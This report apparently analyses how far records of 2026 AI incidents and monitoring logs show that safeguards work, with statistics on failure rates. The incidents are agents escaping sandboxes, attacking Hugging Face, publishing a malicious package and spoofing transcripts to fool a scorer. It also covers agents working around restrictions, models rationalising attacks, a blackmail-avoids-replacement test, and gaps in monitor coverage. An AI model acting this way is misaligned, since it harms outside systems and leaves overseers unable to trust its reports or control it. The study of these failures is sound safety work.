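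Removing the package presumably stopped further installations, so it limited the harm but did not prevent it. An hour also looks quick compared with the response to an earlier attack on a package called telnyx (PyPI, 2026). The first report arrived an hour and 45 minutes after the upload, and quarantine took a further hour and 57 minutes. That quarantine was automatic, and reports from PyPI's pool of trusted reporters can trigger one.

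The removal of Claude's package is evidence of a system that could respond to the next such package if the same process removed it, but not if somebody just happened to notice it. A reviewer would have to find out who removed the package and what alerted them before crediting the process. Even then, two cases would be too few to say how fast PyPI usually responds.

The system that leaked the security company's credentials was reportedly a scanner. Ordinary users can protect themselves by waiting before they install a new release, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. Anyone who waited a day would have avoided this package, which was available for an hour. A scanner that looks for malicious new packages cannot wait in the same way, so it needs to examine them somewhere that holds no useful credentials.

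In AISI's test, the maintainer rejected the agent's malicious code before any harm occurred, which makes this case a more complete success. The test was also demanding, because the agent invented supporters. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who used the project.

This is good evidence that human review stopped one attempt, but it doesn't show how often review would stop others. A maintainer who recognised the code as malicious would probably reject a similar proposal again, while one who simply disliked an unexpected change might accept a more polished version. AISI could ask the maintainer why they rejected it, which is an advantage of reviewing a human check instead of a model's conduct.

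Modal, a company that rents out computing power, is a weaker example. During the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent took over an application run by one of Modal's customers. Modal has confirmed that its own platform and the isolation between customers were not compromised. But OpenAI describes agents using the application as a base for reaching other systems, not trying to break into Modal's platform. Unless they did try, the episode didn't test Modal's isolation and isn't evidence that it is strong.

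### The cases compared

| Case | Safeguard tested | What stopped or limited the harm | How anyone noticed | What came next, or could have | Case for crediting the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running OpenAI model | Sandbox, limited access, monitoring | Staff paused access | OpenAI does not say | Wider use with the same faults | Good for limited access and pausing; unclear for monitoring; the sandbox failed |
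| Attempt to get online, 8 May | Network restriction | The attempt failed | No alarm mentioned | Agents got online by 26 May | Good for that attempt only |
| Clean-up of the package repository, July | Repository's access controls | Staff closed known routes and replaced the server | Outage and security alert | A new message board, then the attack | Good for the routes closed; none for removing the board |
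| Alert of 19 July | Monitoring and staff response | Staff stopped the evaluations | Security alert | Further misuse of OpenAI's systems | Good, but too late for Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face's lock-out | Control of credentials and access | Lock-out, after many agents had stopped for unknown reasons | Hugging Face's own response to the attack | Continued access for the remaining agents | Good against those agents; weak against the full attack |
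| Altered software image | None known | Apparently no machine used it | Later investigation | An evaluation machine running the agents' code | None; probably chance |
| Agent that declined to attack | Trained conduct | The agent stayed out | Transcripts read afterwards | The attack continued without it | Weak; over 90% of 533 agents joined |
| Email to a dataset's owner | Trained conduct | Another agent objected | Transcripts read afterwards | Manipulation of a real person | Fair, but a single case |
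| Malicious package on PyPI | PyPI's removal process | Removal after about an hour | Not established | More installations | Partial; 15 systems had installed it |
| Malicious code in AISI's test | Human review | The maintainer rejected it | Review of the proposed code | Malicious code reaching the project's users | Good for this attempt; success rate unknown |
| Modal's platform | Isolation between customers | No known attempt to break it | Modal checked its platform | Access to other customers' systems | None without evidence of a challenge |

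## What large records of uneventful runs can show

Besides the published cases, developers have records of runs in which nobody found a problem, and the largest searches of such records now cover hundreds of millions of transcripts. A simple statistical method can turn a clean record into an upper limit on the failure rate. But that limit depends on how many of the runs challenged the safeguard and what share of breaches a review would have found, and developers rarely publish either number.

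### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time something tests it, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A weak safeguard would need remarkable luck to produce a long clean record. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they still allow is the one for which:

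(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. A developer with 100,000 independent clean runs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about 3 in 100,000, or 0.003% per run. The approximation works even for small numbers of trials. For 30 clean trials, it gives 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

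The bound of 0.003% means that if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower. The bound does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.003%, because that chance also depends on how likely various rates seemed beforehand.

A record with a few failures is still useful. The upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 7.8/*n* after three, so a single failure in 100,000 runs raises it only from 0.003% to 0.0047%. In a large record, the difference between no failures and one matters less than an error in counting the trials.

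### Runs, challenges and missed breaches

Suppose only 200 of the 100,000 runs contained a challenge. Only those 200 tested the safeguard, so the bound is 1.5% per challenge, 500 times the bound per run.

Both figures are correct. If 0.2% of runs contain a challenge and the safeguard fails in at most 1.5% of challenges, then at most 0.2% × 1.5% = 0.003% of runs end in a breach. The figure per run is low because challenges were rare, and it would rise if they became more common. If the developer gives its agents harder work, in which one run in five contains a challenge, the bound becomes 20% × 1.5% = 0.3% per run. Over another 100,000 runs, that allows up to 300 breaches, while a manager relying on the old figure would expect at most three.

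Reviewers also miss things. If a review would find only half of all breaches, the chance that a challenge leads to a breach that somebody finds is *p*/2. The clean record limits *p*/2 to 1.5%, so it limits *p* to 3%. More generally:

upper bound per challenge ≈ 3 / (number of challenges × share of breaches the review would find)

When that share is zero, even a long record gives no bound. This happened at Anthropic, with a safeguard meant to stop people misusing a model rather than to contain the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, a setting switched off the filters against biological weapons work for contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. It also switched off logging of anything the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had this access and produced some 133 million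 exchanges. The lack of alerts over those eleven months was therefore not evidence that nobody had misused the models.

Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own report, a language model flagged 62 transcripts, excluding those from deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The search counts as evidence because it could have found misuse, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much misuse the model would have recognised.

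Counting the challenges is harder than counting the runs. A developer could read a random sample, but it has to be large. If 2 of 1,000 sampled runs contain a challenge, the best estimate for all 100,000 runs is 200. But with a count of only two, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to about 720, so the bound per challenge could be anywhere from 12% to 0.4%.

### When the rule breaks down

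The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Runs of the same evaluation usually aren't, because they share a task, a model and a network configuration. If the 100,000 runs come from 50 evaluations with 2,000 runs each, and a configuration error would let the agent out in every run of an evaluation or in none, the record contains only 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6% of evaluations. Weaker correlation between runs also reduces the effective number of trials. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *r* is the correlation between them. With groups of 2,000 and a correlation of 0.01, 100,000 runs are equivalent to about 4,800 independent ones.

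Trials within a single run can also depend on one another. In Anthropic's experiments, the internal model that had stood down at a real company backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of restarts. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of the runs would stop within roughly 120 actions. If a model that has continued once tends to continue again, it might never stop. The 5.5% figure is consistent with both possibilities, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

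The system also has to stay the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, in the month after disclosing its July incidents, the company introduced a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation. These changes should make containment safer, but the older runs tested a system the company no longer uses. AISI's simulated company network showed that replacing the model matters even more. A developer that replaces its model should restart its count of uneventful runs unless it can explain why the old record still applies.

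If an agent learns from its failed attempts, the safeguard's failure rate may not stay constant, even if nobody changes anything. OpenAI's package repository stopped the first known attempt to get online on 8 May, but by 26 May agents leaving notes for one another had reached the internet. When each failed attempt helps the next agent, the safeguard becomes more likely to fail as the clean record grows, so a longer record is a less reliable guide to future runs.

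Even if every assumption holds, testing supports only fairly modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered software so critical that it may fail no more than about once in a billion hours, a standard used for airliners. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the software for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show that it meets this standard. They argued that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, can help demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the standard.

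They also showed how little a clean record promises about the future. If assessors begin with no strong opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for a certain time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. For a safeguard, treating every failure rate as equally likely at the start gives:

chance that the next *n* challenges are clean, after *n* clean ones = (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1)

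After 200 clean challenges, the chance that the next 200 are also clean is 201/401, or about 50%. An engineer who knows why the safeguard works can reasonably be more confident, but the extra confidence comes from the explanation, not the record.

Time limits AI developers less than aircraft makers, because developers can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, but few of those runs challenge the safeguard. To show that a safeguard fails no more than once in 10,000 challenges, a developer needs 30,000 challenges without a failure. If only 0.2% of runs contain a challenge, that takes 15 million runs.

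A developer can shorten this by creating challenges on purpose. Anthropic now asks outside partners to have the model try to escape the sandbox before an evaluation starts, under close human supervision, and to do so at length because some evaluations consist of thousands of runs. By the rule of three, if 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the escape rate is 1% per attempt, which still allows an expected ten escapes in an evaluation with 1,000 challenges. Limiting the expected number to one would take 3,000 failed attempts. A model told to escape may also try different things from one trying to finish a task, so these attempts are only partly representative.

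### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic has published the largest searches for containment failures. The first began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. AI agents searched the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs, and by the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents. The following month, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed.

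Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which included cybersecurity evaluations, many other evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person more than 75 working years at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

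It is tempting to divide the failures by the transcripts, but the answer depends almost entirely on which numbers one picks:

| Failures counted | Divided by | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs in the first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs that made up those incidents | 141,006 runs in the first search | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts in the last search | 1 in 120 million |
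| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |

The apparent rate falls by a factor of about 2,500 between the first row and the third, although Anthropic had found one more incident. The rate fell because the company had added hundreds of millions of transcripts from work in which a breach of this kind was presumably much less likely, not because the models had become safer. The unit also changed from runs to transcripts, and one run can leave several transcripts if the agent starts subagents.

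The number of failures is also uncertain. One incident consisted of four runs of the same evaluation, and in all four the model attacked the same company, whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. These runs could count as four failures or as one error repeated four times. The four incidents are not independent trials either, because the same outside partner built all the evaluations they came from.

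A more basic problem is that it is unclear which safeguard these counts measure. In every incident, a configuration error had left the internet open, so network isolation was already missing and the model's trained conduct was the main safeguard left. The failure rate for trained conduct is the seven runs in the four incidents divided by the number of runs in which a model had a working connection and a reason to use it. That rate would be 0.7% if there were 1,000 such runs and 14% if there were 50. Calculating the failure rate for isolation would instead require knowing how many environments were supposed to be sealed and how many of those were open.

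Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs only as ones in which Claude could have obtained internet access. US Representative Casar (2026) complained in a letter on 2 September that the company had not fully answered his questions about which period, models and types of evaluation the figure covered. He had also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and the company disclosed the fourth a week later.

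Casar pointed out in his letter that the earliest incident known at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two days earlier, Anthropic had said that it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used automated reviews to check only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Before July, the absence of known incidents was weak evidence that none had occurred, because most of the transcripts that could have contained one had never been reviewed.

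The first search missed the fourth incident because nobody had included the right set of transcripts. Accuracy tests would not reveal this weakness, since they measure only how well a search recognises breaches in the transcripts it covers. Before relying on a search that found no breaches, a reviewer should check the list of transcripts against an independent record of what ran, such as the bills for computing time.

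The last search found all four known incidents again, which is a small test of its accuracy. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time, so this result alone cannot rule out a search that misses half. The result may also overstate the search's accuracy, because Anthropic had already found these incidents by similar methods and staff knew what they were looking for. The first stage could have missed a breach that left no network address in the transcript. The second stage could also fail, because a model's reasoning can mislead the model reviewing it, as happened when Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident.

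Still, the last search makes a large number of undiscovered incidents unlikely. Suppose it had a 50% chance of catching each incident like these, independently of the others. If five more were hidden in the records, the chance of missing them all would be 0.5^5, or about 3%. On those assumptions, Anthropic can be fairly confident that fewer than five remain. That limit is more useful than a rate to an organisation that has to decide whom to warn.

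Anthropic also ran monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that used its sandbox tooling, the company found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to the compromise of an outside system. Readers cannot calculate a failure rate from this without knowing how many times models tried to escape. Developers could publish that number alongside the number of escapes, which would often reveal more than searching another million transcripts.

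### What routine monitoring counts

Developers also monitor their own use of AI agents continuously, rather than only searching records like these after an incident. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports figures OpenAI released in March for agents that write code for its employees. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of it ending and sends suspicious cases to staff. It covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its coverage. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for the most serious misconduct, such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system.

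If the record contains at least 20 million sessions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 top-level alert in 7 million sessions. To bound the rate of serious misconduct, we would also need to know what share of it the monitor would catch, which OpenAI says it cannot yet measure confidently for ordinary use. The monitor did flag every case that employees had reported independently. If there were 30 such reports, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 10%, and if there were 300, it would be 1%. Both bounds would apply only to the kind of misconduct that employees notice. The monitor also had a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI concedes that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

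The 1,000 moderate alerts may greatly undercount agents' challenges to OpenAI's restrictions. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) lists working around restrictions among the behaviours that OpenAI calls common, meaning that each occurs in less than 1% of traffic. One per cent of 20 million sessions is 200,000. In one case, an agent that was refused access tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a permitted approach. If OpenAI counted such attempts and recorded how many the restrictions stopped, it could calculate a failure rate per challenge.

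The small gap in coverage may matter more than its size suggests. The missing 0.1% of 20 million sessions amounts to 20,000, mainly from custom and local setups. If agents behave unusually in unusual setups, the missing sessions are not a random sample and could contain a large share of the problems.

OpenAI's figures also cover only standard internal use of coding agents, while the agents that got online in May and attacked Hugging Face in July were in training and evaluation runs. The March figures could have been completely accurate and still have given no warning, because ordinary coding isn't representative of evaluations in which agents face tasks they cannot solve.

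Anthropic's coverage is lower, but it has published more about what its monitoring misses. Its alignment risk update of April 2026 describes two monitors for internal use. One checks only what the model writes, and for the most common agent software it covers everything the model writes with extended reasoning. The other also checks what the model was responding to. It covers a 25% sample of the exchanges in which those agents take significant actions, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and anything the first monitor flags.

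A sample of a quarter of the exchanges will probably include part of a harmful course of action, because such a course usually takes several steps. If each exchange is sampled independently, the chance of reading at least one of ten harmful exchanges is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is only 2%, and it takes about 350 harmful exchanges to reach 50%. A developer's report of "no alerts" would therefore be much weaker evidence of safe behavior at the 0.2% rate than at the 25% rate.

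Researchers review only a small part of what the monitors flag. The second monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, and further filters removed 95% of those flags. Researchers looked at around 50 cases a week from both monitors, a number that largely reflects how much they have time to read. If misconduct doubled, they might still review 50 cases a week, so a steady count doesn't show that misconduct is steady.

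Anthropic tested the filters by planting five transcripts of staged misconduct in a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. This is the right kind of test because it measures the share of breaches a review would find, but five cases are too few to measure it well. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. The filters also withheld two real cases that the monitor had flagged, in which a model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the filters were aimed at more dangerous kinds of behaviour. A count of only the cases that researchers saw would have left out both deletions.

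Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably catch serious misconduct even if it missed individual cases, because a model that misbehaved once would probably do so again. The argument holds even for a model whose goal was to attack exactly once. If its choices at each of *n* opportunities are independent, its best strategy is to attack with probability 1/*n* each time. The chance of exactly one attack is (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1), which approaches about 37% as *n* grows. In the remaining 63% or so of cases, the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice, and each additional attack gives monitoring another chance to catch it.

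A large record can reveal a pattern even when the monitor is mediocre, but only if the monitor's misses are independent. If the attacks fall in a blind spot, the monitor will miss the tenth for the same reason it missed the first. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring. It doubts that its Mythos Preview model would exploit them, partly because the model did not name them when asked to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses. That is some evidence that the model did not know about the gaps, but a model that meant to exploit them would have a reason not to mention them.

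Monitoring can miss misconduct even when nobody exploits a gap in it. As rud.is recounts from the August report, an employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check this against.

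## Judging why a model behaved well from its reasoning, its answers and its internals

Complete monitoring would have shown what that subagent deleted, but not necessarily what it meant to delete. Similarly, a success review can show that a model stayed within its limits without showing why, and the reason affects whether it will do so again. A model may stay within a limit because it respects the limit, because it suspects a test, or because it sees no way around the limit. Only respect for the limit should carry over to new situations. A model that suspected a test may act differently when it thinks the situation is real, and one that saw no way around the limit may break it after finding a way.

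Reviewers can look for the reason in the model's chain of thought, in its answers to questions, and in its internal activity.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It can make a model's safety record look much better than it should. Suppose a model stays within its limits in 950 of 1,000 tests. It does so in all 800 tests where it suspects it is being tested, but in only 150 of the other 200. In real work that raises no suspicion, it might cross a limit 25% of the time, compared with 5% across all the tests.

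Researchers have measured this effect by adding or removing remarks about being in a test from a model's reasoning, with mixed results. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that such remarks made models less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement they measured after training against scheming may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that the remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. These studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so they may all be correct. A reviewer would have to measure the effect for the model under review.

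Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses the times it suspects a test without writing it down. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which found such mentions extremely rare in its own evaluations, treats its count as a lower bound. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, although they never mentioned being evaluated. To study unstated suspicions, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that, unlike ordinary models, puts a marker in its answers when it takes itself to be in an evaluation. Researchers can then look for answers that contain the marker but whose reasoning never mentions a test.

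In the 2026 incidents, suspecting that the environment was fake seems to have made models behave worse. When Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents, its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had described the environment as fake. Since they were right, it is hard to say what they would do in a real environment. In about a quarter of the runs where the older Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions, it accepted that the computer systems were real but thought the people it met were bots or actors.

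A model may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the model interpreted its situation and what it thought it could do as a result.

### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic's main method was to read each passage of reasoning together with the action that followed it. This can reveal a lot. For example, the agents behind the Hugging Face attack wrote openly about how to fool the program they thought would score their work.

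Experiments show that models' stated reasoning often leaves out what decided their answer. Researchers typically add a hint suggesting an answer to a question, then check whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

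Both of those models are now old, and *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that the rates depend on the task as well as the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites cases where a model kept reasoning long after it had settled on an answer.

Breaking into a system takes many steps of planning, so much of the plan probably has to appear in the chain of thought, while stopping takes very little planning. Readers may therefore learn more from a chain of thought about how a model attacked than about why it held back, which would make it less useful for success reviews.

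A model's silence about tests is also weak evidence that it didn't suspect one. Suppose a model suspects a test in 40% of runs and mentions the suspicion in a quarter of those, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints. It then says nothing about a test in 90% of runs, which include 30% where it suspects one and 60% where it doesn't. So if a transcript doesn't mention a test, there is still a 30/90, or 33%, chance that the model suspected one.

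### The claim Anthropic withdrew

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July 2026, it said Claude had believed the real systems it attacked were part of an exercise. Anthropic's prompts had told the models they had no internet access, and the models' reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' trained behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated Anthropic's explanation of what Claude believed as fact, reporting that Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious package "believing it was part of a simulation".

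The transcript already contained reasons for doubt. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' identity and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim, writing that it should not have made such strong statements about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models were reckless in pursuing their task and reasoned in a biased way, favouring whatever justified carrying on.

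The most striking evidence of bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed each command result from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation and taken no position on the other 27%.

The comparison is less direct than it looks. Anthropic asked the copies whether each result looked real, but nobody asked Mythos 5 during the run. That difference explains little of the gap, because even among the results on which Mythos 5 took a position, it called only about 1.5% real. The copies also had not read the prompt ruling out internet access, which gave Mythos 5 a sensible reason to discount some of the evidence.

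Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that the internet is simulated, and each realistic result is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one such result, the chance that the internet is real is 10/109, or 9%. After three independent results, it is 1,000/1,099, or 91%. Results from one simulation are not fully independent, since a good simulation would look realistic throughout. Still, Mythos 5 saw such evidence over hundreds of actions and had good reason to reconsider whether the internet was simulated, but it never tested this systematically.

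The internal research model did run such tests, and the gap was smaller. Separate copies classified 66% of its evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the model's own reasoning at the time.

Anthropic also does not claim that Mythos 5 knew the truth, and it found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone. It remains unsettled what Mythos 5 believed, or whether "believed" is the right word. Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

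The same mistake is easy to make about good conduct. In July, Anthropic cited the internal research model's decision to stop as one reason for "cautious optimism", but when it later resampled the model, it found that the model rarely stopped so promptly. When an agent declines to join an attack and writes that the attack is unethical, its motive is less clear than its conduct. A reviewer can record what the model wrote and look for other evidence before recording what it believed.

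### Transcripts that agents had falsified

All of this assumes the transcript is accurate, but METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of theirs. The agents wrongly thought a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such substitutions. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

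Every substitution that METR found was an obvious small test. METR cannot rule out that it missed more careful forgeries, which would be harder to spot. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity, often because the agent's virtual computer had reset.

The agents showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning. They discussed the substitutions openly in it, and the transcripts also showed the steps they took to set up the substitutions. In this case, the chain of thought helped expose false records of actions. But these agents wrote only about fooling an automatic scorer, and the chain of thought might not help in the same way if agents were trying to fool people.

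In a success review, a transcript could mislead reviewers by showing a harmless command or a failed attempt when something else took place. Reviewers can check transcripts against records the agent could not reach, such as network logs kept on a separate system. If the transcript shows no outside connection but the network log does, the reviewer should trust the log.

There are also often too many transcripts for people to read. AI agents did most of METR's reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits and producing well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". They were too charitable to the attackers and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. METR also could not rule out that the agents had lied, since they ran on a model that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would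 have noticed them.

An AI reader that sides with another agent could credit that agent with good motives as easily as it excuses bad ones. Anthropic also used language models to classify much of its evidence, and it trusts comparisons between two conditions more than any single percentage. A classifier that wrongly counts one answer in ten as an admission of harm will do so in both conditions, so the direction of the difference will probably still be right.

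### Questioning a paused model

A reviewer can also ask the model for its reasons. Anthropic cut a transcript short at a chosen point, added a message from a human asking what was going on, and recorded the model's reply. This simulates interrupting the run. Because the transcript is only text, researchers can ask many times, at any point and in any wording.

Mythos 5's answers varied greatly with the moment. Anthropic asked it throughout the run whether its actions might affect real systems:

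| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it decided to upload the package | About 88% at the peak |
| About 180 actions later | About 15% |
| When it published the package | Close to zero |
| Near the end | About 30% |

Anyone who questioned the model only when it published the package would have concluded that it detected no danger. The late rise came just after the software replaced the earlier part of the transcript with a summary, as it does when a transcript gets too long. The model's answers may therefore have depended partly on what text remained in its context.

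The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that operators would not see, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. Alternatively, the model may take the offer of privacy as a hint that it has something to confess, which would make its private answers less accurate rather than more honest. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking both versions of the question in runs where the model had done nothing risky.

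Asking Mythos 5 to explain itself often made it less forthcoming. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% without new evidence.

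Follow-up questions changed Claude Opus 4.7's answer in the other direction. The model said 89% of the time that its target was a real company and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant. Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no permission. This was correct, but the questions had practically given it the answer, so its reply reveals little about what it had thought during the attack.

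Answers about what a model would do are no more dependable. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it then carried on, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it was doing. It may have sincerely believed that it should stop if the target was real, but it also decided for itself when that principle applied. When a model states the right rule, a reviewer should check whether it recognises when the rule applies.

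### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools analyse the model's internal activity, so they do not rely on it to report its own reasons. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate these into English. They train two modified copies of the model together. One writes a paragraph describing an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone. The researchers measure how well this works as follows:

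share of variation explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction whether or not the paragraph is true, and many paragraphs contain invented details. One autoencoder, given a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. But the general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and then confirm them by other methods. In one test, according to the paragraphs, Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the paragraphs to describe a mouse, converted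 the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the paragraphs had captured something the model was using.

In a test they also describe, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who was going to replace it, and declined. The model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the autoencoder's paragraphs included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A reviewer with only the transcript might have credited the refusal to the model's values. The paragraphs do not prove that the model refused because it was suspicious, since it might have refused anyway, but they make the refusal weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation.

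To measure such suspicion, the researchers took 50 random points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if the paragraph for any of them referred to an evaluation. If 1% of paragraphs wrongly mentioned an evaluation and the errors were independent, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware, so the researchers needed a comparison with ordinary use. Only 2 of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's staff counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method detected awareness on 26% of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems. The difference suggests that the method detects something real, but a model can recognise a well-known benchmark without solving its problems any differently.

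Anthropic applied the autoencoders to the Mythos 5 incident. The model described the environment as simulated in its text at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoders' paragraphs indicated that it was real. Anthropic also used the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. Activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. The model may have had doubts that it did not write down, but the difference is small, and Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own.

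Signs of rationalisation were weaker still. When Mythos 5 told questioners that its actions were harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly indicated that the model was justifying itself in 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4%. Anthropic acknowledges that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text the model was writing, which argued that its surroundings were simulated.

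The internal research model produced the same signal in 10 of the 210 answers where it said it would stop but carried on. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and did stop. This is the right comparison, but the sample may have been small. If it included only the 15 remaining answers, there would be about an even chance of finding no signal even if the signal were equally common in both groups.

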